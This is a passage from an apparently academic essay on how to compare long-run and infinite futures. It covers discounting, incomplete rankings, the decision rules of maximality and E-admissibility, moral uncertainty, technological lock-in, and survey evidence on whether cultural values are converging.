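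Zame also claimed that, for almost all pairs of futures, a strict ranking with finite anonymity cannot put one above the other. *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams* (Greinecker and Nielsen, 2025) identifies an error in that proof and shows, with a small change to Svensson's argument, that a complete ranking can strictly order almost all pairs. This ranking also depends on the Axiom of Choice, so nobody can use it to compare futures. The error does not affect Zame's other theorems.

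### Discounting later generations

The usual way to get a complete ranking that people can calculate is to give each generation a little less weight than the one before. If each counts δ times as much as its predecessor, with δ between 0 and 1, the value of a future is

V = u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …

This total is always finite as long as welfare stays within fixed limits. The resulting ranking is complete and continuous and satisfies strong Pareto, but it violates finite anonymity, since (1, 0, 0, …) now beats (0, 1, 0, …). It also ranks the pair in the table, with x ahead by (1 − δ)/(1 + δ), which is about 0.005 if δ is 0.99. x leads entirely because its first generation is better off.

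In a paper, Ramsey called discounting "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on weakness of imagination. Yet in an earlier talk to the Apostles, a private Cambridge society, he had remarked that the eventual death of the world has almost no present value at compound discount. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) reports the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that Ramsey was expressing his personal discount rate in the talk and discussing a whole society's rate in the paper.

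The strongest practical argument for discounting is that, without it, early generations can be required to give up a great deal for later and richer ones, because investment usually yields more than it costs. In a simple model in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the best share of output to save is (μ − ρ)/(σμ), where μ is the return on investment, ρ is the yearly discount rate, and σ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. With a return of 5 per cent and σ equal to 1, a discount rate of 0.1 per cent implies saving 98 per cent of output, while a rate of 3 per cent implies 40 per cent.

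But raising σ in the same formula reduces the sacrifice without discounting. If ρ is zero and σ is 3, society saves a third of its output, because the model then gives more weight to equality between poorer and richer generations. Discounting can also be harsh on later generations. Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal found that in an economy that depends on exhaustible resources, consumption on the best path under discounting eventually falls to zero.

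Someone who discounts must also choose a rate, and the choice can reverse a ranking. In the example of shortfalls, the second trajectory is better only if δ is above about 0.59, which means a yearly rate below about 1.8 per cent if a generation lasts thirty years. The first trajectory is therefore better at 3 per cent a year, and the second at 0.1 per cent. People who cannot agree on the rate may still not agree on the ranking.

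When futures last many thousands of years, even a low discount rate favours the near term in most comparisons. Ramsey considered a rate at which welfare loses half its weight every century. At that rate, welfare a thousand years from now counts about a thousandth as much as welfare today, and welfare in ten thousand years counts less than 10⁻³⁰ as much. Such weights are hard to accept unless one already believes that people in the distant future matter less.

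### The possibility of an end

Discounting has a better justification if civilisation may end. Later generations may never exist, which lowers their expected welfare even if their welfare would matter just as much. If the chance of extinction is the same in every generation, the expected total is finite. This argument supports only as much discounting as the risk warrants, and it fails if the risk falls quickly enough. Suppose the chance of extinction is 1/4 in the first generation, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on. Civilisation then has an even chance of lasting for ever, and the expected total may again be infinite.

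Others may deny that the future is infinite, since the stars will stop shining. With finitely many generations, we can rank futures completely by adding up welfare and treating every generation alike, but the ranking can depend on when the last generation lives, which nobody knows. If x and y in the table end at the same time, x is better by 1 unit if the last generation is odd-numbered, and y is better by 1 unit if it is even-numbered. Anyone who gives an endless future even a small probability also faces the original problem, because an infinite total multiplied by a small probability is still infinite.

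### Accepting an incomplete ranking

People who reject discounting and cannot rule out an endless future can still use the comparisons that do not depend on completing the ranking arbitrarily. *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics* (Pivato and Fleurbaey, 2024) surveys "core" rankings, which every ranking with certain desirable properties must be compatible with. Relying only on such comparisons looks like the most defensible position, since the accepted conditions provide no reason for the missing ones.

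An incomplete ranking can still guide a choice. *Constructing the Optimal Solutions to the Undiscounted Continuous-Time Infinite Horizon Optimization Problems* (2008) adopts a rule from the economist William Brock, who counted a path as optimal if no other attainable path overtakes it. Such a path need not overtake every other path, so several paths can be optimal. If x and y were the only options, both would be optimal.

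In some cases, every path is overtaken by another. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry attributes to Gale, infinitely many generations share a cake that never spoils or grows, and each generation gains less from each additional slice. Moving some cake from a generation with more to one with less improves any unequal division, so another path overtakes it. The only equal division gives every generation nothing, which is the worst outcome.

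## Rules that reject some futures and leave several standing

Gale's cake example, in which every division is worse than some other, depends on having infinitely many options. If a decision-maker compares a finite number of futures and "better than" never runs in a circle, there is at least one future that no other beats. Even an incomplete ranking can then shorten the list of candidates without emptying it. How short the list becomes depends on the rule the decision-maker uses and on which futures belong on the list in the first place.

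### Which futures are realistic

The philosopher John Danaher has proposed mapping the values that future societies might hold, and he acknowledges that most of these possibilities are not worth exploring. A society that values only the pleasure of scratching one's knees is technically possible, but nobody needs to plan for it.

Jeroen Hopster's *Future value change* offers a test for excluding such cases, based on a distinction between real and realistic possibilities. A real possibility is anything that could still develop from the present state of the world, whether or not anyone knows it. A realistic possibility is one that people judge could develop, given what they know. It must be consistent with that knowledge and have some positive support, such as a well-understood mechanism or a historical precedent. Nothing we know strictly excludes the knee-scratching society, but nothing supports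 it either, so it is not a realistic possibility.

The list of values can also grow over time. Danaher suggests that existing moral theory gives a fairly fixed set of goods, such as pleasure, knowledge and friendship. Hopster replies that sustainability does not seem reducible to any of these, and that people clearly articulated it as a value only in the last decades of the twentieth century. Later generations may therefore judge a future by standards that nobody uses today.

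A possibility can be realistic without being likely. Climate scientists have rated an overturning of the Gulf Stream this century as highly unlikely, but Hopster thinks it probably counts as realistic, and it would do great harm. He advises planners to look first for the most damaging changes and then ask whether they are realistic.

This test probably works better for the next few decades than for the far future. Settling other stars has no precedent, and a future may lack support only because nobody has studied it, so it seems sensible to treat a failure as provisional. Suppose all four futures in the earlier example pass: A (10 for welfare, 2 for control), B (2, 10), C (5, 5) and D (4, 4).

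### Dominance, maximality and E-admissibility

| Rule | A future survives if | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | no rival is at least as good by every standard and better by one | A, B, C |
| Maximality | no single rival is better at every acceptable weighting | A, B, C |
| E-admissibility | it is best, or tied for best, at some acceptable weighting | A, B |

Dominance removes only D, and because it needs no weights, people who disagree about the importance of welfare can all accept it.

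Maximality gives the same result here if every weight on welfare from 0 to 1 is acceptable, but it can reject more futures if the range is narrower. Suppose a future scores 3 for welfare and 5.25 for control. C does not dominate this future, which has slightly more control, but C has the higher combined score whenever the weight on welfare is above 1/9. If the acceptable weights run from 0.3 to 0.8, C scores higher at all of them, so the future is undominated but not maximal.

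C is maximal because no single rival outscores it at every weight. C always scores 5, which is more than A scores when the weight is below 3/8 and more than B scores when it is above 5/8.

E-admissibility is stricter because a future must score at least as high as every rival at some single weight *w*. A scores 2 + 8*w* and B scores 10 − 8*w*. Both score 6 when *w* is one half, and one of them scores more than 6 at any other weight. C is never best. A compromise with equal scores for welfare and control would survive only if each score were at least 6.

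In some cases, E-admissibility needs a dominance rule as well. If zero is an acceptable weight on welfare, a future scoring (1, 10) ties with B at that weight and so counts as best, although B is plainly better. Seamus Bradley's *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* therefore considers a version of E-admissibility that also removes dominated options.

### Whether the compromise should survive

The dispute over C matters because decision-makers often need a further rule to choose among the remaining futures. A rule that selects the future with the best worst-case score would select C, but only if C had not already been rejected.

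Levi (2006), in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, defends the stricter rule with a political example. Two allied leaders must agree on what to do about a war. George wants to stay the course, Tony wants to leave at once, and both rank a phased withdrawal second. If each man's favourite option scores 1 and his least favourite 0, and the phased withdrawal scores below 0.5 for both, no average of their views puts it on top. Levi calls it "second worst" in that case and thinks they should reject it. The two groups in the earlier example, with weights of 0.8 and 0.3 on welfare, score C at about 0.29 and 0.19 on this scale, so C is in the same position. The groups might still settle on C in a bargain, but Levi has in mind people trying to decide from a shared point of view.

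His reason is that suspending judgement between several weightings means treating each as a permissible basis for choice. Stewart, in *Conditional Choice with a Vacuous Second Tier*, explains that this neutral position preserves whatever the rival views agree on. Whatever weight the decision-maker eventually gave welfare, they would reject C while A and B were available, so the rival views agree on rejecting it.

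Stewart illustrates the rule with an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the others are yellow or blue in unknown proportions. One bet pays $3 on red or blue, another pays $3 on red or yellow, and a third pays $1.50 whatever happens. At least one of the first two bets has an expected payoff of $2 or more for any mixture, so the third is not the best bet on any view of the urn.

Levi also holds that if two weightings are permissible, so is every weighting between them. This can save a good compromise from rejection. Suppose C improves to (7, 7), so that it scores 7 at every weight. It loses to B at a weight of 0.3, where B scores 7.6, and to A at 0.8, where A scores 8.4. If these were the only permissible weights, E-admissibility would still reject C. But Levi would also permit a weight of one half, where A and B each score 6, so C survives. Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish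 accept E-admissibility without requiring that intermediate weightings be permissible.

Bradley prefers to stop at maximality. His main objection to E-admissibility is that it makes whether C is permissible depend on what else is available. C is permissible when A is the only alternative, because C is better at low weights on welfare, and when B is the only alternative, because C is better at high weights, but the rule forbids C when A and B are both available. Bradley thinks this is wrong, just as it would be odd for a diner who would choose steak over fish and steak over chicken to refuse steak when the menu offers all three. Levi accepts the consequence and concludes from it that people cannot always decide what is permissible by comparing options two at a time.

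The restaurant example makes Bradley's principle look more secure than it is. A diner who chooses steak over fish presumably likes steak more, whereas C is not better than A or B. The reason to choose C over A is that welfare may matter little, and the reason to choose it over B is that welfare may matter a lot. These can't both be true, so it isn't obvious that surviving each pairwise comparison should count for much when all three are available.

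A lottery could also count against C. If the decision-maker can toss a fair coin between A and B, the toss has an expected score of 6 at every weighting, which is always higher than C's score, so C is no longer even maximal. However, Bradley sees no reason why an unavailable lottery should count against an available option, and few governments could choose between A and B by tossing a coin.

Both the stricter rule and the lottery argument depend on adding weighted scores, which lets high welfare make up for very little control. Someone who dislikes lopsided futures might multiply the two scores instead. C then gets 25, while A and B each get 20. If multiplying is an acceptable way to evaluate futures, C is best on one acceptable view and is E-admissible after all. Anyone drawn to C should probably look for a missing view like this before rejecting Levi's rule.

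The range of acceptable weights may matter more than the choice between the two rules. Bradley admits that maximality is too permissive because it keeps options that are almost dominated. A future that scores 0 for welfare and 10.01 for control, for example, beats B only if the weight on welfare is below about 0.005. If weights that low are acceptable, both maximality and E-admissibility keep this future. Narrowing the range to between 0.4 and 0.8 makes both rules remove it. They also remove C, because A always scores at least 5.2 within that range.

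### Rejecting without endorsing

Bradley distinguishes two ways to interpret the options that remain after a rule rejects the others. On the strong reading, the remaining options are all equally good, and the rule supports choosing any of them. On the weak reading, the rule is only a reason not to choose the options it rejects. For example, a vegetarian who rules out every dish containing meat has not judged the remaining dishes equally good, and may dislike some of them.

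Bradley thinks only the weak reading fits when no single scale ranks the options. Suppose A and B have both survived, and A+ (11, 2) becomes available. A+ dominates A but not B, so A drops out and B stays, which could not happen if A and B were equally good. Robert Sugden makes a similar point with two racing cars, one faster and the other more manoeuvrable. The faster car wins if they race alone, but the more manoeuvrable one wins when there are other cars on the track.

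On the weak reading, Jitendranath is right that not being ruled out is not in itself a reason to choose an option. Bradley holds that a rational choice must be undominated, but that being undominated is not enough to make a choice rational. He examines several candidates for a stronger rule, and each conflicts with some other principle he finds compelling.

### Exact weights and expected choiceworthiness

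A critic may say that the decision-maker creates the difficulty by refusing to settle on an exact weight. A weight of 0.55, say, would put A first and settle the choice. The decision-maker has to do something, and anyone who chooses A acts as if the weight were at least one half.

But choosing A is compatible with every weight from one half upwards, so the choice doesn't reveal an exact weight. And if several weights are equally permissible, adopting 0.55 is only an indirect way of choosing A, because the decision-maker could have adopted 0.45 and got B. The critic has a much better case if the weight expresses uncertainty about which moral view is correct, because probabilities can then help to determine the weight.

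MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, argue that people should decide in this way whenever they can. An option's choiceworthiness on a moral theory is the overall strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is correct. The decision-maker multiplies this by the probability of the theory, adds up the results across theories, and chooses the option with the highest total:

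EC(x) = p₁CW₁(x) + p₂CW₂(x) + …

Suppose a decision-maker gives a probability of 0.6 to a theory on which only welfare matters and 0.4 to one on which only control matters. If a point is worth the same on both theories, A has an expected choiceworthiness of 6.8, B has 5.2, C has 5 and D has 4. MacAskill and Ord argue against a rival account called "My Favorite Theory", on which people follow the theory they find most probable. This account also selects A here, but it would do so even if the control theory implied far higher stakes.

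It is hard to compare how much is at stake on each theory. If a point of control on the second theory is worth *k* times as much as a point of welfare on the first, A's total is 6 + 0.8*k* and B's is 1.2 + 4*k*. B is ahead if *k* exceeds 1.5, but neither theory determines *k*. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Ord and Krister Bykvist propose that many theories share a scale of choiceworthiness that belongs to none of them in particular. Comparisons between theories can then be true or false, but the proposal doesn't show which are true.

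An unlikely theory can also determine the decision. If the theory about control has only a 0.01 probability, B still ranks higher once *k* exceeds 99. This is a serious worry in long-run decisions because a theory that counts every future life may imply far larger stakes than one that doesn't.

One way to avoid comparing scales is to treat the theories as voters. A Borda count, for example, gives each future one point for every future a theory ranks below it, and these points can be weighted by the theories' probabilities. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, C wins with 2 points, ahead of A with 1.8, B with 1.2 and D with 1. But without D on the list, A wins with 1.2 points, ahead of C with 1 and B with 0.8. It is hard to see why D should affect the choice between A and C, since both theories rank D below C.

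The case for estimating *k* anyway is that the alternatives do not avoid the problem. Following a favourite theory ignores the stakes on the others, and counting votes uses the number of theories listed in place of the stakes. A rough estimate at least compares the stakes, and it may be enough to settle the choice. Someone who thinks *k* is somewhere between 2 and 10 can choose B without knowing more. If *k* could be anywhere from 0.5 to 10, the effective weight on welfare runs from 0.75 down to about 0.13, and A and B both remain E-admissible. The decision-maker can then assign probabilities to the possible values of *k*, provided there is a true one. If there isn't, the estimate can't be accurate or inaccurate, and it is no better than the arbitrary weight of 0.55.

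### Hare's case of the small bonus

Policies have uncertain results, so the rules also have to deal with chance. The two coin-toss policies mentioned earlier are an instance of a puzzle from *Take the sugar* (Hare 2010). The "sugar" is the small bonus in the second policy.

| Policy | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A (10, 2) | B (2, 10) |
| Bonus | B+ (2, 11) | A+ (11, 2) |

The resulting futures are unranked whichever way the coin lands. But the bonus policy has an expected score of 6.5 for both welfare and control, compared with 6 for the plain policy, so it is better by both standards before anyone has chosen how to weight them.

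Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, give a similar argument about careers. A person cannot rank being a lawyer, which pays better, against being a poet, which is more fulfilling. One gamble leads to law on heads and poetry on tails, and the other reverses the careers and adds a dollar to the salary in each. The reasons of fulfilment cancel out and the financial reasons favour the second gamble, so they conclude that the person ought to prefer it. They appeal to stochastic dominance, the principle that one gamble is better than another if it gives the same chances of better results, whichever side of the coin brings each result. *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) also defends the principle for cases where some outcomes cannot be compared.

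A simple version of the argument uses a third policy, which leads to B on heads and A on tails. Since the coin is fair, this policy seems exactly as good as the plain one. The bonus policy improves on the third policy whichever way the coin lands, so it should also be better than the plain one. A critic can dispute that the third policy and the plain one are equally good, because they also lead to unranked futures whichever way the coin lands.

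Hare leans towards a rule he calls prospectism, which considers every coherent way of filling the gaps in a person's ranking. It permits an option if it has the highest expected value on at least one of these completed rankings. This is close to E-admissibility, and it forbids the plain policy because the bonus policy has a higher expected value on every completed ranking.

In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield reject prospectism and defend Competitiveness, the principle that an act is permissible if its result would be no worse than any alternative's, however the world turns out. If the coin lands heads, the plain policy yields A, which is no worse than B+. If it lands tails, the policy yields B, which is no worse than A+. The plain policy is therefore permissible, even though the alternative adds a bonus. They apply the principle only where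 the act does not affect how probable each state of the world is. Otherwise, someone who hears an air-raid siren could justify staying out of the shelter by reasoning that they will either die or survive, and that in both cases they would rather not sit in a shelter.

An appeal to full information supports the same verdict. The decision-maker knows that they would not prefer the bonus policy's result once they had seen how the coin landed, so the argument concludes that they have no reason to prefer that policy now. Francis and Gustafsson answer that people cannot always defer to their better-informed selves. Suppose someone may bet on heads, bet on tails, or not bet. They know that with full information they would prefer one of the bets to not betting, but if the odds are poor they should still decline both.

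They also show that it is risky to treat unranked results as cancelling out. Consider three policies and three equally likely states of the world.

| Policy | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A+ | B | A |
| Second | A | A+ | B |
| Third | B | A | A+ |

The first policy has a better result than the second in state 1, and their results are unranked in the other two states. If unranked results cancel, the first policy is better than the second. By the same reasoning, the second is better than the third, and the third is better than the first. Bales and colleagues find a stronger version of their principle, Competitiveness, plausible. That version would require a person who compares the policies two at a time to make choices that form this cycle. Competitiveness itself avoids the problem because it only specifies which choices are permissible.

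*Hard Choices Made Harder* proves that no decision theory for people with such gaps can satisfy all of a handful of separately plausible constraints, so each side has to give something up. The argument for the bonus looks stronger when the gap comes from a conflict between two standards, since the plain policy is expected to do worse by each. To defend the plain policy, the decision-maker has to give special importance to how the futures compare overall, which is the one comparison they cannot make. The same reasoning favours a coin toss between A and B over C, if the toss is really available.

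The bonus determines the choice only when the chances of A+ and B+ are nearly even. If the bonus policy leads to A+ with probability *p* and to B+ otherwise, its expected welfare is 2 + 9*p* and its expected control is 11 − 9*p*. Both exceed the plain policy's 6 only if *p* is between 4/9 and 5/9 (roughly 44 to 56 per cent), and hardly anyone can forecast the distant future that precisely. Outside that range, the bonus policy does worse than the plain policy by one of the standards, and if every weight is acceptable, the two policies have no ranking.

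## Does history lead to a common state or a single ideal?

The rules for rejecting futures leave both A and B on the list. Choosing between them would matter much less if every trajectory eventually reached the same state, whatever people did. Several writers have predicted such a common state. Others have gone further and claimed that history is heading for a single ideal, which people ought to help it reach. This second claim needs more support, because a common state may be a bad one, such as extinction.

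### Industry, recognition and technology

*Industrialism and Industrial Man* (1960), by the economist Clark Kerr with John Dunlop, Frederick Harbison and Charles Myers, argued that industry imposes similar institutions on every society that adopts it. Industrial technology keeps changing, so it needs workers who are literate, trained and willing to move. This requires mass schooling and weakens people's ties to the village and the extended family. Large factories also need managers, and rules about pay and dismissal that workers will accept. Any government that wanted industrial output would have to supply these things, whether it was run by a king, communists or colonial officials. Kerr and his co-authors expected the result to be "pluralistic industrialism", in which the state, firms and occupational associations share power.

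In *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued that modern science pushes countries towards similar economies, because those that ignore it lose wars and fall behind. But a dictatorship can run a market economy, so he explained democracy by the desire for recognition, an idea he took from Hegel. People want others to acknowledge their worth, and he thought that only a liberal democracy, which gives all its citizens equal rights, satisfies this desire.

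Both arguments explain why some institutions fail, but they are less successful at showing that only one kind can work. *Is modernization widening cultural differences?* (Talhelm, 2026) gives the example of Japanese universities. They have laboratories, doctoral students and tenure, as American ones do, but they more often hire their own graduates and tend to tie pay to seniority. The sociologist Shmuel Eisenstadt called this kind of variety "multiple modernities". China is a harder case for Fukuyama. By Talhelm's figures, its output per person rose from about $100 to about $10,000 between 1982 and 2020, but it did not become a liberal democracy. Fukuyama's defenders can reply that forty years is a short time, but they would then need to say how long such a case must last to count as a counterexample.

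A third argument, from Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009), concerns only technology. His "Technological Completion Conjecture" is that if scientific and technological work never effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Research funding can change the order capabilities arrive in. But as instruments and general understanding improve, a neglected technology may become so easy to develop that even a tiny effort will succeed.

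Bostrom, a philosopher, describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop however long people worked on it, or people might be able to develop it but never do so. Someone could also accept the conjecture and still expect research to stop before it is complete.

Even if the conjecture is true, it does not imply that civilisations will reach a common state. Bostrom points out that people who have a capability may use it in different ways or not at all, and that the order in which technologies arrive may affect what happens. Two civilisations could both learn to rewrite their own genomes, and one could forbid it. The people in A and B could have exactly the same technology, but one society could use it to manage people's lives while the other left them alone.

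### When early events decide the outcome

Whether trajectories reach a common state depends partly on whether the effects of early events wear off. In *The History of Contingency and Future-Oriented Thought*, Moynihan (2026) borrows a distinction from physics between ergodic and non-ergodic systems. An ergodic system keeps returning to all its possible states, so its distant future does not depend on where it began. A non-ergodic system may enter a state it can never leave, as a species does when it goes extinct.

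Suppose that in each century a free society has a 10 per cent chance of becoming unfree, and an unfree society has a 30 per cent chance of becoming free. If *f* is the long-run chance of finding a society free, then

f = 0.9f + 0.3(1 − f), so f = 0.75

This holds whatever the society was like at the start. The effect of the starting point is multiplied by 0.6 each century, so after ten centuries it is less than one percentage point. The common state is a pattern of change rather than a fixed condition, because individual societies continue to gain and lose their freedom.

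If an unfree society can never become free again, every society will eventually be unfree. This is also a common state, though a much worse one. If a free constitution can become permanent as well, there is no common state, and each society's future depends on whether it becomes unfree before its free constitution becomes permanent.

The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem thought that civilisations on different planets would develop in different directions. In *Votum separatum*, an excerpt from his book *Summa Technologiae*, Lem (2013) notes that humans needed coal and electricity before they could reach the atomic age. Other environments would require other sequences of discoveries. The inhabitants of a planet whose environment was too unstable to control might develop biological technology first and change themselves to suit the planet. Lem calls this planned "autoevolution" and thinks humans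 fail to recognise it as intelligent only because they prefer to attack the matter around them.

This is speculation, since nobody has observed another civilisation, and Bostrom could accept all of it as a difference in the order of discovery. But the word "important" in his conjecture is a problem, because a society that has adapted itself to its planet may have no use for the capabilities humans consider important, and may stop looking for them. Lem expected such civilisations to have different goals as well as different tools.

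In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur showed how trajectories can separate even when everyone starts in the same environment. The article considers technologies that become more useful as more people adopt them. Suppose half of all buyers value technology P at 10 and technology Q at 6, and the other half value P at 6 and Q at 10. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each adoption adds 1 to that technology's value for all later buyers.

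At first, people buy whichever technology suits them. But once P is five adopters ahead, even people who naturally favour Q do better with P, because the lead of 5 outweighs their preference of 4. Everyone then buys P. The same happens if Q gets five ahead. Until then, each buyer is equally likely to raise or lower P's lead by one, so one technology is certain to win eventually. This takes 25 buyers on average, and each technology has an even chance of winning. If adoption added nothing to a technology's value, the order of arrival would not matter in the long run, and each would end up with about half the market.

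The winner may also be the worse option. Suppose each adoption adds 2 to the value of Q but only 1 to the value of P. After a thousand adoptions, Q would be worth just over 2,000 to everyone, and P just over 1,000. But there is a 1 in 32 chance that the first five buyers all happen to favour P, and if they do, every later buyer will choose it too. Arthur called this lock-in. More generally, lock-in is an event after which some feature of the future can no longer realistically be changed.

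The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, which the economic historian Paul David discussed in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). According to David, the layout dates from the 1870s and helped keep the type bars of early typewriters from jamming. Typists learned the layout employers used, and employers bought the machines typists knew, so QWERTY survived after jamming stopped being a problem. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936. David cited US Navy experiments in which the extra speed of Dvorak's layout repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

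Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They argued that the Navy's experiments were badly designed and that Dvorak, then a naval officer, may have been involved in them. A 1956 study for the US General Services Administration retrained one group of typists on Dvorak's layout, gave another group extra practice on QWERTY, and found no case for switching. Liebowitz and Margolis also doubted that people often get stuck with a much worse technology, since the owner of a better one can profit by subsidising its first users.

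Liebowitz and Margolis seem to be right that there is little good evidence that QWERTY is much worse. But this doesn't show that QWERTY would have won whatever happened. French typists use a different layout, AZERTY, and have no more reason to change than anyone else. The choice between A and B is similar, since early events could settle it permanently without either outcome being clearly worse. Liebowitz and Margolis's point about subsidies is also less reassuring when a constitution or a moral code gets locked in, because it has no owner who would profit from replacing it.

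### Forty years of survey evidence

The best evidence on whether values are converging comes from the World Values Survey, which has questioned people in more than a hundred countries since 1981. Its *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) places societies on two scales. One runs from traditional values, which give religion a large role, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise security, to self-expression values, which emphasise freedom and tolerance.

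The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, who developed the map, think economic development moves societies along these scales. Their book *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* argues that as people become more secure and independent, they give higher priority to goals such as freedom. An earlier study of 65 societies, *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values* (Inglehart and Baker, 2000), found that development went along with more rational, tolerant, trusting and participatory values. But a society's Protestant, Catholic, Orthodox, Confucian or Communist heritage continued to affect its values. Inglehart described societies as moving on "parallel trajectories", which would give them a common direction but no common state.

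Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, found that countries' trajectories diverged overall instead of running parallel. They used answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries that took part in the survey more than once between 1981 and 2022. For each of the 40 questions about values that appeared in every wave, they put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated each country's average. The standard deviation of these averages, which measures how much countries differ, rose over time on 27 of the 40 questions. Talhelm puts the overall rise at 28 per cent.

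The largest increases were in attitudes to individual choice and obedience. Between the first wave and the last, the standard deviation rose by 141 per cent for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94 per cent for prostitution, 61 per cent for euthanasia and 42 per cent for whether children should learn obedience. These percentages could be misleading because few countries took part at first. One of Jackson and Medvedev's analyses covers 11 countries in the first wave and 52 in the last, so they also examined 33 countries with data for the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. These countries' values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but they found no significant change between the 2000s and the 2010s.

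Some of the comparisons between individual countries are especially informative.

| Question and countries | Earlier | Later | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience is an important quality in children: Australia, Pakistan | 39%, 32% | 18%, 49% | 7 to 31 points |
| Divorce is justifiable (0 to 1): Australia, Pakistan | 0.45, 0.10 | 0.74, 0.15 | 0.35 to 0.59 |
| Homosexuality is justifiable (0 to 1): Canada, Hong Kong | 0.49, 0.29 | 0.74, 0.44 | 0.20 to 0.30 |

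Canada and Hong Kong had similar incomes in both 2000 and 2020, so the widening gap between their tolerance scores is hard to explain by wealth alone. Both scores rose by about half. Because Canada started higher, the absolute gap grew, but the ratio between the scores barely changed.

A widening gap may also be temporary. Suppose support for divorce rises steadily from 10 to 90 per cent over forty years in one country, and the same rise begins in another country twenty years later. The gap grows to 40 points in the first twenty years, stays there for the next twenty and closes over the final twenty. Researchers who stopped after forty years would report divergence followed by a plateau, which is roughly what Jackson and Medvedev found. But a delay doesn't explain every case. Pakistanis came to value obedience more while Australians came to value it less, and average support for the most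 divisive values barely changed across Asia and Africa.

The survey also shows some convergence within regions. Rich countries tend to have similar values, and this remained the strongest association Jackson and Medvedev found. But the association between geographic proximity and similar values more than doubled, from 0.16 in the first wave to 0.35 in the seventh. If this continues, the world may settle into several regional patterns rather than a single global one.

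Talhelm suggests that wealth sometimes lets people act on values they already had, so societies with different values can become less alike as they get richer. His evidence comes from China, where regions that historically grew rice tend to be more collectivist than those that grew wheat. Between 1982 and 2020, both kinds of region became much richer, and the correlation between rice farming and measures of collectivism, such as the share of three-generation households, rose from 0.18 to 0.38. China has only about thirty provinces, so this increase may be due to chance. Talhelm also accepts that development has similar effects almost everywhere on behaviour that depends directly on money, such as divorcing, living alone and having fewer children.

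More recent data on everyday behaviour are closer to what Inglehart expected. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about what is appropriate in ordinary situations. Norms were more permissive overall than twenty years earlier, though stricter about the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour. The eighth wave of the World Values Survey, which began in January 2024 and is planned to finish in 2026, may help to show whether the gaps have started to close.

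These findings count against the idea that trade and technology quickly make everyone's values alike, but we can infer little from them about the next thousand years. Jackson and Medvedev acknowledge that the divergence may be specific to the decades after decolonisation and the Cold War.

### Progress, the Omega Point and evolution

People who believe in a single ideal have usually claimed to know where history is going and why that outcome is good. In his *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind* (1795), the Marquis de Condorcet divided history into ten stages and predicted that the tenth would bring equality between nations, greater equality within them and the improvement of human beings themselves. He argued that tyranny and superstition rely on ignorance, so they will disappear as printing and education spread knowledge.

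Condorcet believed that nature joins truth, happiness and virtue together. Without this belief, his argument shows only that people will know more, and knowledge can help a tyrant too. In 1785, he also showed that one majority may prefer X to Y, another Y to Z, and a third Z to X, even if every voter has a consistent ranking. People could therefore give up all their factual errors and still have no ideal that a majority prefers to every other.

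The Jesuit priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin thought history was leading to a union of minds. In *The Phenomenon of Man* (1955), he argued that matter forms increasingly complex arrangements and that consciousness increases with complexity. He believed humans had surrounded the Earth with a layer of thought, which he called the noosphere. Because humans cannot spread out forever on a closed sphere, he expected their minds to grow closer together until they met in the Omega Point. He thought people would become more fully themselves in this union, and he identified Omega with God.

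The biological part of this argument is weak. In *Full House* (1996), Stephen Jay Gould explained how complexity could grow without any drive towards it. Life began near the minimum possible complexity, so random change could only spread towards greater complexity. The maximum complexity rose over time while most organisms remained bacteria, and this process has no end state that it is heading towards.

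John Stewart, a writer on evolution (not the Stewart who discusses the urn), makes a more secular argument in his chapter of Vidal's *The Evolution and Development of the Universe* (2009). He thinks evolution moves towards cooperation on larger scales and a greater capacity to adapt. Molecules combined into cells, cells into organisms and organisms into societies. In his view, this process will continue beyond a certain point only if intelligent beings decide to advance it. Stewart wants humanity to commit to doing so, even though people may never learn where the process leads.

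### From where development leads to what people should choose

A claim about the direction of development does not by itself show what anyone should choose. David Hume argued that conclusions about what ought to be need more than premises about what is. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore raised a similar objection to Herbert Spencer's evolutionary ethics: someone can agree that a form of conduct is more evolved and still sensibly ask whether it is better. Bostrom similarly avoids the word "progress" in favor of "technological development" because greater capabilities need not improve anything. Condorcet, Teilhard and John Stewart all need a further premise that connects direction with value.

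Even if a future state is inevitable, that is no reason to favor it. If it will arrive whatever people do, there is no point in advising them to choose it. They might adjust to it or try to make the transition less painful, but they might do the same if the state were terrible. John Stewart does not think the process he describes is inevitable. He says it will stop without a deliberate commitment, so he has to explain why people should not let it stop.

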